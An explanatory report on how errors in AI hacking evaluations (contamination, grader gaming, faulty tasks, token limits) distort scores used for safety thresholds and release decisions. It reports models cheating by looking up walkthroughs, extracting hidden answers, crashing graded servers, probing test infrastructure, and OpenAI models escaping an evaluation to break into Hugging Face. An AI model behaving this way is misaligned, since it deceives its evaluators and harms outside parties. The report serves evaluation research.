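# How errors in AI hacking tests affect safety thresholds, government reviews and release decisions

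## How AI hacking ability is tested and who uses the results

AI hacking tests measure how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes in the UK and the US and a few private firms also run their own. The results help determine which safeguards a model needs, who may use it, and whether its developer may release or export it.

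A model scores higher on a hacking test than its ability warrants if it looks up an answer, and lower if it reaches its computing limit halfway through a task. Neither problem is rare. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its hacking tests and reported that raising the computing limit changed how capable the models appeared. How much these errors matter depends on what the tests consist of and who acts on the scores.

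### Types of hacking test

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, which testers borrowed from competitions between human hackers. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, where the model can reach it only by getting past some protection. The model passes if it submits the right string. In British government tests from 2024, testers typically told the model only that the flag was at a certain web address and asked whether it could find it. Tasks vary widely in difficulty. Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks that Stanford researchers collected from four competitions, ranges from a task that the fastest human team solved in two minutes to one that took the fastest team almost 25 hours.

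An exploit-writing benchmark starts one stage later in an attack. The tester gives the model a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and asks for an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. For example, if a program crashes when someone sends it an overlong file name, the model has to write a file name that makes the program run a command the model supplies. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of a Chinese model, includes one such benchmark, ExploitBench. Because the model is given the flaw, a high score is not direct evidence that it can discover zero-days, the flaws that nobody has yet reported or fixed.

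A cyber range is a whole simulated network. The best-known example is "The Last Ones", which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes as a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The private testing firm Irregular notes in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular built a set of longer scenarios for this reason.

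Ranges are still easier than most well-run networks. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its newest range, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is more realistic because it tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. But failures are harder to interpret, since nobody knows beforehand whether a given target has a flaw to find.

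All of these formats test a model working alone, but many company safety thresholds concern how much a model helps a person with little training. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, lists controlled trials as a way to measure this in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These trials compare people who have AI help with people who have only ordinary resources, such as a search engine.

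### How a run works

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it attack anything, testers put it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. A joint report by the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers OpenAI's o1, which is now outdated, but it describes the test setup in unusual detail.

The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a command, which the harness runs on an isolated virtual computer. The harness then adds the output to the record and sends the updated prompt to the model. This repeats until the model submits the flag or reaches a limit. In the o1 test, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and Ghidra, a program that translates compiled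 software into code that people can read.

On Cybench, o1 had a limit of 100 messages per attempt. Newer tests usually set a budget of tokens (short pieces of text) instead. In its April 2026 tests, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. Each score therefore applies only to the budget and harness used. Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no common standard for tools and prompts, which makes their results hard to compare.

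An automatic grader then checks whether the submitted flag matches, but not how the model got it. The pass rate, the share of tasks marked as solved, therefore includes solutions by any route, and someone has to read the transcripts to learn which route a model took. For o1, the US institute's own specialists and experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read some of the transcripts, mainly to judge how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak.

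Model output is partly random, so a model may fail a task that it solved an hour earlier. Testers deal with this by repeating each task, and they can then report the result in two ways. Write $p_i$ for the chance that the model solves task $i$ in one attempt, with $N$ tasks in the set. The expected scores are

$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

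Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@$k$ is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. On Cybench, o1 had a Pass@1 of 34.5% and a Pass@10 of 45%. Pass@10 is the better guide for an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked and loses nothing by trying again, while Pass@1 is better for one whose first failure alerts the defenders.

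Both figures are rough because the test had only 40 tasks. The standard error on the 45% was 8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 29% to 61%. The best comparison model scored 35%, well inside that range. The task-by-task results are somewhat more informative, because o1 solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. US AISI and UK AISI also warn that their error bars don't include any difference that another harness would have made.

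### Why testers switch safeguards off

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they often add monitors that block dangerous output. In a hacking test, a refusal looks like a failure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, refuses 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. A model that refused test tasks at a similar rate would look harmless even if it were good at hacking.

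Safeguards also fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by the end of 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, users can easily remove its trained refusals and disable any monitors. Testers therefore ask the developer for a version without the protections when they want to know what a determined attacker could get from the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies testing before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to release.

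The drawback of testing a model with its hacking safeguards disabled is that the headline number describes a version of the model the public cannot use. AISI gives this warning about its Zero Energy results, which it obtained this way.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models, write the safety frameworks that specify what a result should trigger, and publish system cards, which report each model's tests and safeguards. They also make the release decision, so the same company often produces the score and acts on it.

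AISI, a British government organisation founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025. It builds some of its ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on defending computer networks. Anthropic and OpenAI work with AISI voluntarily. The o1 report cautions against treating its results as a verdict on whether a system is safe or fit for release.

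AISI's American counterpart was called the US AI Safety Institute when it tested o1. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its July 2026 test of Kimi K3 is still under the CAISI name. The center belongs to the Commerce Department and has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that three of its senior officials would move there. Critics quoted by ABC News worry about political influence on the findings, while others expect the center to gain standing and perhaps money.

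The NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, lent experts to the o1 test. It now has a much larger role, because under Executive Order 14409 it determines which models exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability. The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking ability in August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. A month later the scheme's text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

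Outside government, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. AISI applies this method to hacking. Irregular, which works directly with developers, tested OpenAI's model on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and 22 smaller tasks for *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private so that no model can have seen them in training, but this also means that outsiders largely can't check the test's content.

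### From a test score to a decision

Several people or groups handle the score from an AI hacking test before it is used in a decision. Each makes a further judgement about the result, and they tend to leave out some of the test conditions when they pass it on.

| Step | What it adds | What often drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Task result | A pass or fail for one attempt | The route the model took |
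| Benchmark score | An average over tasks and attempts, with a margin of error | Which tasks failed, and whether through inability, refusal or a technical fault |
| System card | Comparison with earlier models and the developer's interpretation | Confidence interval, token budget, number of attempts, tools allowed |
| Safety-framework category | A judgement on whether the model has reached a described level of ability | The numbers themselves, and with them any margin of error |
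| Government assessment | A second tester, often with private tasks and another harness | Task details, and sometimes the entire result, for reasons of secrecy |
| Decision on release, access or export | Conditions on who may use the model and with which safeguards | Whether the tested version had its safeguards on or off |

Some of this loss happens within a single document. The o1 report explains the 100-message cap in its methodology section and gives the Cybench score with its standard error in the results section. The summary of the hacking tests gives 45% against 35% but omits the cap and the standard error. The same summary gives o1's score on a group of British "apprentice"-level tasks as 46%, but the results section gives 36%. The comparison model scored 46%, so somebody probably copied the wrong figure. Error bars also need labels, because those in the o1 report show one standard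 error, while those in the Kimi K3 chart show 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as long for the same uncertainty.

The largest inference is from a test score to a risk category. Frontier Model Forum advises basing that decision on combined evidence from several tests, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced that early results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", the top hacking level in its safety framework. The following month SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench and that OpenAI had said the classification required additional safeguards before release.

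The perfect score alone could not have justified that classification, because Critical ability includes finding unknown flaws or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and ExploitBench gives the model the flaw. OpenAI had other evidence, including two zero-days that the model found on its own and a chain of flaws that gave it full control of a hardened operating system. The test also cannot distinguish this model from a much stronger one, because both would score 100%.

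News coverage can again leave out or play down the test conditions after a government has published them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, includes the model, the test and the time, but the disabled safeguards are mentioned only in the summary. An official who remembers the headline may assume the public version of the model can do the same.

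The final decisions are choices among a few options. A company can release a model, limit it to selected customers or hold it back, and a government can allow or block an export. An eight-point standard error in a test score can affect these decisions only if someone earlier in the process has reported it and left a margin for it.

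## What it means for a score to be too high or too low

A tester can call a score too high or too low only after naming the ability it should measure, such as writing exploits for known flaws, and the conditions under which the model has to show that ability. The conditions are the model's tools, token budget and time limit, and whether its safeguards are on. A score is inflated if it is higher than the model would earn through the named ability under those conditions, and deflated if it is lower.

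The same result can be accurate for one claim and too high or too low for another. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run. That result is accurate for the version without safeguards, but it would be too high for the public version, which might refuse to start. OpenAI's o1 scored 45% on Cybench with a limit of 100 messages. That score would be too low as a measure of the most o1 could do if a higher limit would have let it solve more tasks.

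### Systematic error and chance error

A simple model splits a measured score into three parts:

$$M = A(c) + B + \varepsilon$$

$M$ is the measured score. $A(c)$ is the average score the model would earn through the named ability under conditions $c$. $B$ is systematic error, which shifts the score in the same direction every time the tester runs the test. $\varepsilon$ is chance error, which averages out to zero over many runs. The score is inflated if $B$ is positive and deflated if $B$ is negative. A lucky run can also put $M$ above $A(c)$, but that is chance error and may well disappear in the next run.

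This is a shortened form of an equation in *Position* (2025), a paper calling for AI tests to rest on an explicit theory of capability. Psychologists' theories of human testing usually treat any gap between a person's score and their true ability as random noise. *Position* argues that AI models break this assumption systematically, because their behaviour depends heavily on sampling settings, on how they use computation during the test and on the surrounding conversation. The paper's equation therefore has a separate term for each of these influences. Whether an influence counts as an error depends on what the tester has stated. For example, the effect of the token budget belongs in $A(c)$ if the tester reports the budget as a condition, but it becomes part of $B$ if the tester leaves the budget out and readers assume a generous one.

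$B$ is also a net figure, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model looks up the answers to six tasks out of 100 that it could not have solved, and a faulty server makes it fail six others that it could have solved. The pass rate is correct, although twelve of the 100 results are wrong. If someone then fixes the server but doesn't block the lookups, or the reverse, the pass rate becomes wrong, and the shift can look like a change in the model.

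*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that in measurement theory, systematic error is a problem of validity, and random error, which shows up as inconsistent results from the same procedure, is a problem of reliability. Hacking tests can have a lot of random error because long tasks are expensive to repeat. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, completed AISI's simulated company attack, "The Last Ones", in 2 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Even if the true rate were exactly 20%, about one in nine sets of ten attempts would contain no successes, and about one in eight would contain four or more.

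More attempts would narrow that range but would not reduce $B$, because a walkthrough that is online would be available on every attempt. Repetition can make inflation worse with Pass@$k$, which needs only one success per task. If a model cannot solve a task legitimately but comes across the answer in 2% of attempts, it has an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Two definitions of cheating

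Cheating can make a score too high, and the American and British institutes define it differently. In guidance that CAISI, the American institute, published in late 2025, Hamin and Edelman say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, solving it in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

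AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating by each task's scope and rules. A model cheats if it acts outside the scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid, in order to reach the goal by a route that the task was not supposed to allow.

Neither definition requires the model to know that it is cheating. In the background to the CAISI guidance, NIST explains that the measurement depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. AISI also uses the label without implying intent to deceive. This is sensible because intent is hard to establish. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models often described the forbidden action as allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

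The definitions differ on failed attempts. CAISI's covers only tasks that the model solved, while AISI's covers any out-of-scope action, successful or not. AISI found attempted cheating in every model it checked, but says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has gone uncaught in its published results, because its staff read the transcripts. A model can try to cheat often and still have an accurate score if the attempts fail or reviewers catch them.

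The definitions also differ in what a reviewer needs to apply them. AISI's requires a written rule or scope, which makes it easier to check but leaves gaps wherever the task's writer failed to foresee something. CAISI's covers those cases, but the reviewer has to know what the task was for, and testers don't always write that down.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model working on a capture-the-flag task searches the web, finds a published walkthrough and submits the flag, and no rule forbids web searches. If web access is within the task's scope, this isn't cheating under AISI's definition. It is cheating under CAISI's definition, and Hamin and Edelman give this behaviour as an example.

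Whether looking up an answer online inflates a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score for what a model with web access can do with documented flaws is not inflated, provided the model found an exploit and not just the flag. Real attackers search the web too, and public exploit code for widely used software works against any company that has not yet installed the fix, so finding and adapting that code is a real attacker's skill. Looking up the walkthrough for a competition puzzle is different, because it exists only because somebody published the puzzle and its solution, and no such guide exists for the private network an attacker wants to enter. The lookup also inflates any score meant to show whether the model can work out an attack for itself.

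In a second case, from CAISI's own logs, some models crashed the target server on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known flaws. They used a generic denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable, and the grader passed them. CAISI classes this as grader gaming because the models never exploited the flaw that the task was about. Whether it is cheating under AISI's definition is less clear. The server was the intended target, so attacking it was arguably in scope, and crashing it would count as cheating only if the rules excluded that method. Criminals do crash servers, so these passes are evidence of some harmful ability, but a much more basic one than the exploit-writing that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

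Strict grading can also make a score too low. ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark, gives the model a specific flaw in a real program and asks it to use that flaw to take full control. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a model fails if its exploit depends on any other flaw. A model that finds a different flaw by itself and takes over the program therefore scores zero, even though it has arguably done something harder. The zero correctly records that the model didn't use the given flaw, but it understates the model's ability to take over the program. The benchmark's creators also estimate that only 60–70% of its tasks are solvable in the standard configuration, because some of the flaws cannot give an attacker full control. A model that scores 50% would then have solved between 71% and 83% of the solvable tasks.

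The most serious cheating case so far also involved ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models left their test environment during an ExploitGym evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took benchmark solutions.

Under AISI's definition this was plainly cheating, because Hugging Face was far outside the scope of the task. CAISI's definition fits less well, because it covers passes that a model did not earn, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the break-in did not improve the models' scores. A pass that relies on stolen answers is not evidence that a model can write exploits, but the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability. Evaluators usually mark such runs as failures, which gives a low score to a model that has just broken into a real company. A single score cannot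 reflect both facts, so the evaluator has to report the model's conduct separately.

### How METR got three answers from the same runs

Once reviewers have identified the cheated runs, they still have to decide how to count them. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, shows how much can depend on this decision. The evaluation used software tasks, so its numbers don't directly measure hacking ability, but the counting problem is the same.

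METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human expert time $t$. In terms of the logarithm of task length, the curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

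METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, which combines elements of the CAISI and AISI definitions. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

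| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | None published |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

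Each method makes an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. In an invented example of 100 runs, the model succeeds honestly in 40, succeeds by cheating in 20 and fails honestly in 40. Counting the cheated runs as failures gives 40% and assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives 60% and assumes that it could have solved all of them. Discarding them leaves 40 successes in 80 runs, or 50%, and assumes that the model would have done as well on the cheated tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Leaving chance aside, the honest result is between 40% and 60%, provided the reviewers caught all the cheating. If they missed some, it could be below 40%.

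In this example the answers differ by a factor of 1.5. METR's differed by far more because a time horizon is very sensitive to results on the longest tasks, and the suite has few of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. A few extra successes on the longest tasks can push the 50% point far beyond any task in the suite. When METR discarded the cheated runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out both of the higher estimates.

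The confidence intervals are also easy to misread. The range of 5 to 40 hours describes the uncertainty assuming that every cheated run should count as a failure. It doesn't cover the possibility that this rule is wrong, and 71 and 270 hours both fall outside it. In the model above, the interval covers $\varepsilon$ but not $B$.

METR concluded that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, and that it did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Without a robust measurement of its own, METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that the review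 did not change its conclusions.

Besides cheating, uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people causes systematic error in these horizons. It tends to flatten the fitted curve, and for the most capable models, which succeed on most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) tentatively estimated in March that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce an 11.3-hour horizon to about 8 hours.

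No one can convert a time horizon for software tasks into one for hacking. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Quoting an accurate 11-hour result on software as a result on hacking would be a serious error.

### When an accurate score is mistaken for a measure of risk

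An accurate hacking score can also mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that much of the field makes this mistake. A risk assessment, they write, has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard but gives only part of the estimate of how often it will occur. The rest depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more targets at once, needs little expertise and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who the attackers are, whether the technique is new and how many more people it turns into attackers.

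Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, which means using fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write good phishing emails and ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that difficulty writing the emails probably never held phishers back, though they accept that slow adoption of language models could also explain the figures.

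Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran their own test, in which they gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 innocent-sounding requests for help with small technical steps an attacker might need. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% of them correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because this kind of help speeds up known techniques and is of little use to a complete beginner.

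The distinction is sound, but the case study demonstrates it weakly. The risk rating is the authors' judgement and is not based on data about attackers. A model that gets about half its answers right would not have alarmed many people anyway, so a model with an excellent score and a demonstrably low risk would have been a better example. The three models are also long outdated, and the authors say that a much more accurate model with open weights and no safety training could change their assessment.

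The best reply, which they anticipate, is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will find useful, so broad testing serves as an early warning. The Hugging Face break-in made this reply much stronger. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led observers to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack with their safeguards disabled. It cites results on several independent tests, including ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Irregular's FrontierCyber, as well as Epoch AI's own combined index of hacking ability, on which Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol stood far above the earlier trend. Epoch AI made this argument in hindsight, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, although the test results it cites came first.

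The incident showed that abilities measured in tests can carry over to real systems, but since no human attacker was involved, it did not show that criminals will use them. The evidence from 2026 on whether they will is mixed. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, finds that attackers use AI for phishing, cloning websites and some steps of an attack, but sees no increase in the use of zero-days. Old flaws still work well enough that few criminals need a model that discovers new ones. This supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda, but Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence consultancy arguing for more spending in its own field,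 and its account is second-hand. Even so, the claim that attackers are slow to adopt AI looks weaker than it did in 2025.

A test score can also differ from real-world performance in either direction. Because AISI's ranges have lacked active defenders, success there may overstate what a model could do against a well-protected network. A score could also be too low, since Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that a benchmark tests a model with only one harness and that attackers may build a better one. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He also said that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

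*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors by probabilities so that evidence about one updates the estimates of the others. In such a network, a capture-the-flag result informs only specific questions, such as whether the model can devise attacks that a skilled human would recognise as effective, and the rest require other evidence. Some of that other evidence cannot exist before release, because no outside attacker has had the chance to use the model. When deciding on release, the developer can check its measurement of the model's ability but has to guess at adoption by attackers.

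## Why scores come out too high, and how corrections overshoot

Hacking scores usually come out too high because the model saw the solution in training or found it during the test, the automatic grader accepted a wrong answer, or the task was faulty. Testers can correct for much of this by reading the transcripts and removing the invalid passes. But the largest experiment so far suggests that removing them can make a score less accurate.

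### Solutions in the training data

Public capture-the-flag tasks mostly come from past competitions. Players post write-ups afterward that explain how they solved each task and often include the flag. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model's training data may include these write-ups. The model can then submit the flag from memory, or carry out a real exploit that it could not have worked out without the trick described in the write-up.

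The crudest form of score inflation is easy to spot. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated hacking tools, describes models that never interact with the target. They write out an entire imaginary session in one reply, with commands and made-up output, and finish with a flag memorised in training.

Recalled flags seem to be rare in recent tests. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources of the 1,056 flags that six models recovered in 1,435 attempts at 240 tasks from four public benchmarks. In 127 cases, the flag appeared only in the model's own reasoning and never in output from the target, as it would if the model had recalled it. Human reviewers examined all 127 and judged that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine, less than 1% of all the flags recovered. However, this method cannot catch a model that remembers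 a solution and then performs the exploit, because its transcript looks like that of a model that found the solution itself.

Comparing old tasks with new ones can detect both kinds of memory. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. They also ran the agents on 180 public tasks from NYU CTF Bench, drawn from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They used three models that are now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in two harnesses, with three attempts per task and about $3 per attempt. The agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Each model did more than twice as well on the old tasks, but the three ranked in the same order on both sets.

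Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the live tasks may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, gives each event, and found the two groups broadly comparable. But those weights apply to whole competitions, so they are a poor guide to the difficulty of individual tasks.

Lee and colleagues also told two of the models not to use any prior knowledge of the task. Solves fell by about 29%, from 49 out of 360 to 35 out of 360, which they take as a sign that much of the earlier success came from memory. This evidence is fairly weak. A drop of that size would happen by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of runs were independent. In the same instruction, they told the models to rely only on their own reasoning, which may have reduced the models' use of ordinary security knowledge. Nobody knows how well a model can ignore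 something it remembers.

The same problem affects tests of defensive skill. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that some AI coding agents scored too high on a test of fixing security flaws because they recalled the official patch.

### Solutions found during the test

A model with internet access can look up a task's write-up instead of remembering it. CAISI used an AI review tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating, and its staff confirmed each successful case by hand. On Cybench, CAISI found four runs in which a model had solved the task with a solution it found online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the command line and searched them for "HTB", the letters that begin every flag in the competition the task came from. No other model in the logs succeeded this way.

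Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. They call this a lower bound because the review tool may have missed cases.

The answer can also be inside the test environment. CAISI discovered that a configuration file for one Cybench task accidentally contained the flag, and that agents had found it. Cutting off internet access would not have prevented this.

Lee and colleagues measured how much web access can add to a score. They gave one of their two harnesses a search tool and a prompt to start each task with a web search, then ran it on NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or about 62 more solves out of 540 (three models on 180 tasks each). The logs contained 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package and used it to print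 the flag. Cheating could therefore account for the whole gain, although the agent might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on anyway.

The prompt told the agent to search, so this experiment provides little evidence about how often models choose to look up answers. It does show that web access alone can nearly double a score on public tasks.

### Graders that accept the wrong result

A flag is hard to fake. Every model CAISI checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess succeeded. Exploit-writing benchmarks are harder to grade, because the grader has to recognise the effects of an attack, and a model may be able to produce those effects without carrying out the attack.

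The best-documented example is CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks based on real flaws in web applications. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for finding faults in tests of AI agents. They used it to assess ten popular benchmarks and to repair CVE-Bench, which some of the team had built. Seven of the ten had faults in their grading. Cybench, the only hacking benchmark of the ten, passed every check on its tasks and grading but had no protection against contamination.

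*CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two main grading faults in CVE-Bench. One affected nine tasks that call for a time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker sends a database a question, tells it to pause if the answer is yes, and reads the answer from the delay. The grader checked only whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP in a part of the query that the database never ran. The repaired grader requires the agent to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

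The other fault affected three tasks in which the agent has to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server, so agents passed by contacting it themselves. The team noticed the fault because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak reasoner, kept passing a complicated task. The team then changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

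Zhu and colleagues describe the larger reduction as absolute, which would normally mean percentage points, but the overall score can't have fallen that far. Regrading nine of the 40 tasks can lower the average by at most 22.5 points, and regrading three can lower it by at most 7.5. The published figures presumably describe the affected tasks or some other subset of the results. Subtracting 32.5 points from an old CVE-Bench score would overcorrect it.

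Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of logs from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks. That is sixteen times the rate on Cybench. In these cases, the models crashed the server, which CAISI classes as grader gaming. GPT-4o, for example, sent random data to one server until the server stopped responding.

Several models exploited the same loopholes, mostly in a few of the 15 tasks that CAISI charted. They included older models such as GPT-4o and o1, whereas only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded in looking up Cybench answers. So a grading fault can raise the scores of weak models as well as strong ones, and fixing a few tasks may remove most of the error.

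### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are easier than their designers intended. One CVE-Bench task let an attacker open the administrator's page without a password until Zhu and colleagues repaired it. Others are impossible to solve. When Lee and colleagues prepared NYU CTF Bench for their experiment, 26 of the 206 tasks they considered had faults such as missing files or an inconsistent setup.

An impossible task lowers the score of a model that fails honestly, but it can also push a model into cheating. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar problem in July 2026, when faulty prompts led agents to believe they could solve a task only by going outside its scope.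 AISI is now adding checks that the intended solution to each task works.

Pilot runs can expose faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns. If agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

### How often models try to cheat

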